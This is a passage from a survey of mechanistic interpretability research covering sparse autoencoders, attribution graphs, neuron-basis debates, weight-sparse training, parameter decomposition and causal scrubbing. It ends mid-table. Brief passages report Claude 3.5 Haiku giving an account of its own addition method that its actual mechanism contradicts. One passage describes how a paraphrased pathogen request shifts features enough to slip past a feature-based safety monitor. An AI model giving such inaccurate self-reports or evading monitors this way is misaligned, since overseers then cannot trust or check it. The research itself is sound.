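The recurrent layers still contribute to retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that linear-attention layers build the query that the softmax attention layers use to search the text, so patching only the attention heads would miss this half of the circuit. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of memory. They run the model on a context, reset either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state while keeping the other, and then continue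 with a question.

Existing descriptions of how models retrieve an item mentioned earlier in the prompt may not cover these models. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorts models' predictions by which of three known retrieval methods they fit. In two of the three hybrids it tested, RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B, nearly half of the predictions fit none of the three.

The hidden state remains the least explored part of these models. Barez and colleagues list as open questions how recurrent states store information, whether they use superposition, and how to trace effects from one update to the next. None of the studies above traced a circuit in RWKV, and the feature comparison used the residual stream, not the state. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy cannot show whether a recurrent model that forgets a fact failed to store it or failed to read it back. A probe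 on the state could help separate the two. If the probe recovers the fact when the model answers wrongly, the model probably failed to read it back.

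## Tracing computation through learned features

Patching can show that an MLP layer matters for a behaviour, but a layer does many unrelated jobs, so identifying it explains little. The analysis of the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 stopped at the level of layers. For a more detailed explanation, some researchers study single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Others train a second network to find more meaningful units.

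### More features than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, these unrelated responses occur because the network stores many features in few numbers. Suppose a layer must store three features in two numbers. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored pair with that feature's direction.

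If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving only the correct reading of 1. If the first two features are active together, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are read at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for language, since most topics are absent from most texts. Superposition also explains the confusing neurons, because the first of the two numbers changes with all three features and so has no single meaning.

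A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of research on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to models with billions of parameters. In its simplest form, it has an encoder E, a decoder D and two constant vectors b and c:

f = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of feature activations f, and the decoder rebuilds h from that list. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, pushing most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, or by checking which output tokens it promotes.

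Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing circuits because they re-express a layer's contents but not its computation, so the MLP's nonlinear function still lies between the features before it and the features after it. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can then replace the MLP, and an analyst can calculate from the weights how strongly one feature drives another.

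### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ holds the feature activations there, and ŷₗ is the estimate of the MLP's output. Dₖₗ is the decoder from features in layer k to layer l. JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

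Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to many layers at once, produce graphs with shorter paths. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the original model may work in several steps that the shorter graph leaves out. In this case, the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

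The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When it replaced every MLP layer, the model's top next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, from which Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy predictions. That is too inaccurate to study directly, so they correct the replacement separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream. Hold both fixed from here on.
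2. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate. The corrected replacement now has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original on this prompt.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature s to each later feature t, with strength a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the total weight along all direct paths from s to t. Tokens and error terms also have outgoing arrows. The arrows into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.
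4. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.
6. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

For step 4, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strengths of the arrows into each node and rescale them to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence through paths of every length is

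B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, if a feature provides 0.5 of the input to a second feature, which provides 0.6 of the input to the output logit, that path adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the first feature's influence. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

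Step 6 is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same output differently from the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", so it does use the intermediate step.

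They also found planning in rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for a chosen word at the line break, and the second line ended in that word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the relevant features.

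More systematic checks gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original model. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in deeper layers, so short paths in a graph are more reliable than long ones.

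### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a convenient test because an analyst can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when each feature is active. On 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit in parallel:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | Near 36, near 59 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
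| Look up the pair | Near 36 plus near 60 | 6 plus 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The model's answer is 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. The full graph also contains a path of intermediate precision.

The model needs the lookup stage, with its features for particular combinations of numbers, because a feature that reads both numbers directly cannot detect "the sum is 5" without errors. Before its threshold, such a feature has the value u(a) + v(b) plus a constant. Suppose this value is positive, making the feature active, for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The values for those two sums add up to the same total as the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both pairs of sums use the same four inputs. At least one of the latter values must therefore be positive, so the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6.

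Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning would give 92, so the first match may be partly luck.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same two paths as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from written explanations, while training separately produced the method it uses. The model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about the algorithm it uses.

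The lookup feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text with no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume number is the year minus 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is much stronger evidence of a general addition mechanism than success on 36 + 59 alone, although how a citation triggers addition in the model remains unknown.

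### Heuristics or a helix

Two other studies of addition seem to contradict each other. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. They studied ordinary MLP neurons in four models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. In the 8-billion-parameter version, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to explain most of the arithmetic.

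Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron activates on 226 − 68 because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all numbers in that range. Other rules depend on whether a number is even or on its remainder after division. Many neurons each slightly raise the logit of the correct answer, 158, though none identifies it alone. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. A match required a 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and those the rule predicted would activate it.

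Nikankin and colleagues then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The remaining accuracy is consistent with many rules contributing to each answer. Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

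Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models use the Clock, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer trained on modular addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three represent a number a approximately as a combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

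This is a generalised helix, with a straight line for size and a circle for each period T. On the circle with period 10, 36 is 0.6 of a turn from zero and 59 is 0.9. Adding the angles gives 1.5 turns, which is the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 0.95 of a turn, which is the position for 95.

To test the description, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's representation of a number with the fitted helix while running the model on a different sum. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the intended answer by 7.21. The real activation raised it by 8.34, and nine principal components, which summarise the activations without assuming circles, raised it by 6.13. In later layers, the representation at the end of the prompt fitted a helix for a + b. Five MLP layers appear to build this helix, and the layers after them convert it into an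 answer.

Researchers do not yet know how the MLP layers combine two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities of the Clock, but could not isolate that calculation. They also found that the helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together.

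The two accounts are compatible as descriptions of the parts. A neuron that responds to one position on the circle with period 10 would be active for all sums ending in 5, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a heuristic. A neuron that responds to a stretch of the circle with period 100 would favour a range of answers. Haiku's two paths look much like a precise and a rough version of the same scheme. Ameisen and colleagues consider the helix complementary to their findings, but some of their features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

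Researchers disagree about whether the parts amount to one algorithm. There is good evidence for a shared representation, but the evidence for the Clock algorithm's central step is incomplete. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides further evidence of a reusable mechanism. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary base-10 addition even for hours, days and months. To find the time five hours after 22:00, the model would first compute 27 and then convert that to 3. The study isolated 28 neurons that write to waves of particular periods. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the mechanism uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

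All these findings come from models that treat a short number as one token. Gemma 2, which tokenizes each digit separately, must also combine the digits, so its method probably differs.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes and still capture only a small part of what the model does.

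The most serious omission is how attention patterns form. The method holds these patterns fixed, so a graph can trace the information a head copies but cannot show why the head read from that position. In the text about "Aunt Sally", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the matching of the two "Aunt" tokens. That matching is the defining step of an induction head, and Elhage and colleagues could already read it from the weights of small models.

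The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter's position in the list, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. They searched manually and found three features that are active on correct options and affect the answer, but they could only guess how those features direct attention.

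Error terms leave a second gap, since they influence other nodes but have no explanation. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can affect the output. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, an analyst has to compare the prompt with one about an invented name.

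Learned features can be narrower than the concept an analyst wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders split concepts further. Analysts can group features by hand to make a graph readable, but this takes work and makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

### Counting characters on a curve

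In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) went beyond the graph and explained part of how attention works when Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, lines can hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model has to start a new line. The model receives only tokens, so it must work out the character counts itself.

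An attribution graph showed that the computation used the position in the current line, the width of earlier lines, the space remaining and the length of the next word. Ten features represented the position, and neighbouring features overlapped. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features covered overlapping parts of this curve. When the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, the model broke the line in a different place. Removing the six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

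The curve lets an attention head compare two counts by rotation. In a simplified example, a count of i characters is at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and a line width of k is at 2k degrees. If a head rotates the count by 10 degrees, the two match best when k − i = 5, whatever the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when about five characters remain. If both counts lay on a straight line through zero, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak near the end of the line.

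Haiku has several such heads with different offsets. One head's output was similar with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the heads' combined output distinguished the two cases. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues used their account to look for inputs that would cause the model to make mistakes. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt shifted these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new line. The account doesn't yet explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how the model handles a next word made up of several tokens.

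The features described the counting correctly but with unnecessary complexity, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. Replacing ten features with one curve reduced it, but they had to find the curve by hand. They could do this because a character count is easy to measure. Someone looking for a similar curve behind "harmful request" features would have no obvious quantity to plot. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extends the study to openly available models and reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

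### Usefulness and stability

Sparse autoencoders have done less well on practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better and took little compute, and the team reduced its basic research on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple baselines did about as well on tasks where sparse autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets.

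Probes have an advantage in detecting harmful intent because researchers already know what to look for and have labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities the model tracked. Learned features then gave them the right candidates. These results favour probes for monitoring a known property, though learned features can still help with exploration.

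Exploration still requires features that correspond to something in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Researchers can't run the same test on a language model because nobody knows its true features.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured whether features stay active when the wording changes. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Two lists with 11 features in common score 11/29, or 0.38. The table gives averages across layers for some of their models:

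| Model | Second network | One synonym | Synonyms for all content words | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

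Neither type of network is consistently more stable. The scores are optimistic estimates of the worst case, because an untried paraphrase could lower the overlap further. In one example, a synonym swap in a sentence about growing a pathogen changed its main features to ones about workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on the original features would have missed the reworded request.

Low overlap doesn't prove that the features are wrong, because the model may also process the two sentences differently. Ladner and Althoff report that the model's next-token prediction changed on 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. They also retrained a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder to stay accurate under small changes to its input. This lowered the proven upper limit on its reconstruction error by about 90%, but they could guarantee a place in the list for only two or three of the top 20 features. They attribute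 the remaining instability largely to GPT-2 itself. An analyst who bases a claim on particular features should therefore repeat the analysis on several paraphrases and separately record the cases where the model's prediction changes.

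## Working with native neurons or with models trained to be sparse

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders add a second network, and its errors become part of the explanation. As alternatives, researchers are studying the model's own neurons, training new models whose weights are mostly zero, and splitting an existing model's weights into simpler parts.

### The case for the model's own neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misdiagnosed superposition. Cammarata had helped introduce the idea in 2020 with a circuit in the image model InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In the new essay, Cammarata calls that a misreading because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons.

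Much of the essay's evidence comes from image models. If superposition were the explanation, a layer with too few neurons should use the same neurons to represent unrelated things. Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese press summary of the essay, describes a direct test in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons were still interpretable but covered broader categories. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence against superposition in that layer, but the layer has no residual stream, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

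For language models, Cammarata counts neuron poles instead of neurons. In most recent models, an MLP neuron has the activation

a = SiLU(g · x) (u · x)

and adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Here x is the layer's input, g and u are learned vectors, and SiLU is close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. If g · x is 3, the first factor is about 2.9. The activation is then 5.7 if u · x is 2, and −5.7 if u · x is −2. The neuron adds a multiple of w in the first case and of −w in the second, so its two signs can have different jobs. Each sign is a pole.

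In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Results from 2023 were much lower. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These studies used different models and criteria, so we can't treat the difference as a measure of progress.

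The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations makes its job look broader. The figure depends, too, on how similar two uses, such as equivalent idioms in two languages, must be to count as one job. Cammarata attributes many of these mixtures to gradual growth during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might call the neuron's jobs unrelated.

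### What the companion study measured

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's MLP layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

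They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's uses by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had several unrelated uses.

AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in words. Using only a description, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so the description "medicine" might pass this test even if the neuron responds to only one drug. In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

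Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges's team work, sells interpretability products. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with the company. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that neurons are readable, which makes outside tests important.

### Criticism and outside evidence

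*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous group, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the other three families without mixture-of-experts layers. Fully explaining one prediction therefore involves more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

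They also point out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai have not checked whether the same is true of Qwen3.6.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts Goodfire used. Interpretability matters most when a model behaves unexpectedly, so the critic wants tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A description should also predict more about the model's behaviour than a person could guess from reading the prompt.

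Some outside evidence supports the use of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, though the prompts seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

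*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. She does not expect it in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, analysts can read neurons directly but will still find several features overlapping in the residual stream that connects them.

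### Training a model with mostly zero weights

Developers can also train a model to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero. This left each neuron with only a few input and output connections.

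They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that still did the task when every other node was fixed at its average activation. The nodes were individual neurons and channels, which are much smaller units than attention heads. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with the same loss on its training data.

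One of these circuits closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive value at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron has a positive value at a double mark and a negative value at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark, whichever kind it is.
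3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single mark.

The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Some of these components also have other meanings on ordinary code, so the circuit doesn't fully describe what they do.

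A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model treats the list as nested if the average exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, which is high enough, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model wrongly treats the list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Similarly capable dense models had the same error.

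Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models share some representations but don't establish that they share whole circuits.

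### Follow-up tests of sparse models

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the smaller circuits but found that the search can produce a mechanism the model doesn't have. In one test, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule that no real text follows. The search still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

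Another task used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". A circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The two names always differed in gender in the prompts used for the search, so both rules worked. When both names had the same gender, many of the circuits failed completely, while the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81%. Drori had set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results are evidence against the search method, but they don't show whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

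In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time, without choosing a task, and had a language model write a rule for when the removal matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009, that recovers 10%. This rule would pass, since the researchers required at least 75% recovery where the rule applied and at most 25% elsewhere. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of all positions.

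The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column requires reliable success across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

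The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture, and the result strongly favours sparse training. But most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. Also, a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and rewrites its weights as a sum of parts. Take a layer that multiplies its input by this matrix:

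```
| 2  1 |   | 2  0 |   | 0  1 |
| 0  3 | = | 0  0 | + | 0  3 |
```

For the input (1, 0), the second part outputs zero, so we can remove it without changing the answer. For (0, 1), we can remove the first part, and for (1, 1) we have to keep both. A real network's parts don't line up with columns like this, so we have to find them through training.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They looked for parts that give the shortest description of what the network does on each input. But each part was as large as the whole model, which made the method computationally demanding. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor published later that year, split each weight matrix into simple pieces that each read from one direction and write to another. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can act on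 overlapping features.

The successor tests whether pieces are unnecessary by removing random combinations of them, wholly or in part, because removing them all at once can hide their effects. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it by 5, so neither is unnecessary. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition suspected that such cancellation also misleads studies of neurons, but had not checked. Tigges and colleagues rank neurons by activation strength and don't search for a set that preserves the output, which makes this error less likely.

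Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replaced the random combinations with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), trains the pieces of the weights mainly so that each input needs as few of them as possible and the output stays close to the original even under the most damaging removal of the others. A remainder term holds whatever the pieces miss, so the total always equals the original weights.

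Researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the largest model fully decomposed with this approach. VPD gave a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders under standard training, and it also handled attention, which transcoders leave out. Many of the pieces it found spanned several attention heads, and one pair detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers used their account of the model to edit by hand how it predicts emotions.

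A reply under *linkpost interpreting language model parameters* concedes that VPD would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer if all of them are active on every token. The model that the VPD researchers decomposed is only a quarter of the size of the smallest one inneratom-ai tested, though their announcement (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026) describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models.

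### Choosing between them

| | Native neurons | Weight-sparse training | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed | None | A new model | New components for an existing model |
| Main approximation | Ignoring weak activations and summarising strong ones in words | Fixing everything outside a circuit at its average | Running the model with only the components an input needs |
| Parts of the model covered | MLP layers | MLP and attention layers | MLP and attention layers |
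| Largest scale | 35 billion parameters in the detailed study | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 67 million parameters |

Cammarata also reports similar findings about neurons in models with trillions of parameters, but the companion study's sparsity figures come from one model. For an existing large model, neurons are still the practical starting point because they need no extra training. Neurons alone cannot explain why an attention head reads from one token and not another. The two other approaches can address that question, but so far only in small models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their test to frontier models once researchers find a readable way to divide up dense weights.

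## Testing whether a proposed mechanism is the right one

Most of the analyses so far make a claim about what some part of a network computes. A circuit can reproduce the full model's outputs even if the description of what its parts do is wrong. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction test these descriptions as well.

### Causal scrubbing

The method comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation published in 2022. It treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations are interchangeable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example. If a component only detects whether the input is even, we should be able to replace its activation with one from any other even input without changing the output. The full procedure applies this idea to every part of the network at once:

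1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of which parts matter, what each one stands for and which other parts it reads.
2. Pick an input and work backwards from the output.
3. For each part that matters, pick a random input on which the hypothesis gives that part the same value, and use the activation from that input. Treat the parts that feed it in the same way.
4. For parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use activations from any random input.
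5. Repeat for many inputs and compare the performance with the original network's.

The two-unit parity network from earlier is small enough to test by hand. After two digits, u is the number of 1s, v is 1 only if both digits are 1, and the output is u − 2v (1 for odd, 0 for even). Suppose there is also a third unit, w, that stores the first digit, and our hypothesis is that the network computes "at least one 1, but not both". One scrubbed run on the input 10 might look like this:

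| Unit | Claimed meaning | Value for 10 | Inputs we can draw from | Input drawn | Activation used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | At least one 1 | Yes | 01, 10, 11 | 11 | 2 |
| v | Both digits are 1 | No | 00, 01, 10 | 00 | 0 |
| w | Irrelevant | None | Any | 01 | 0 |

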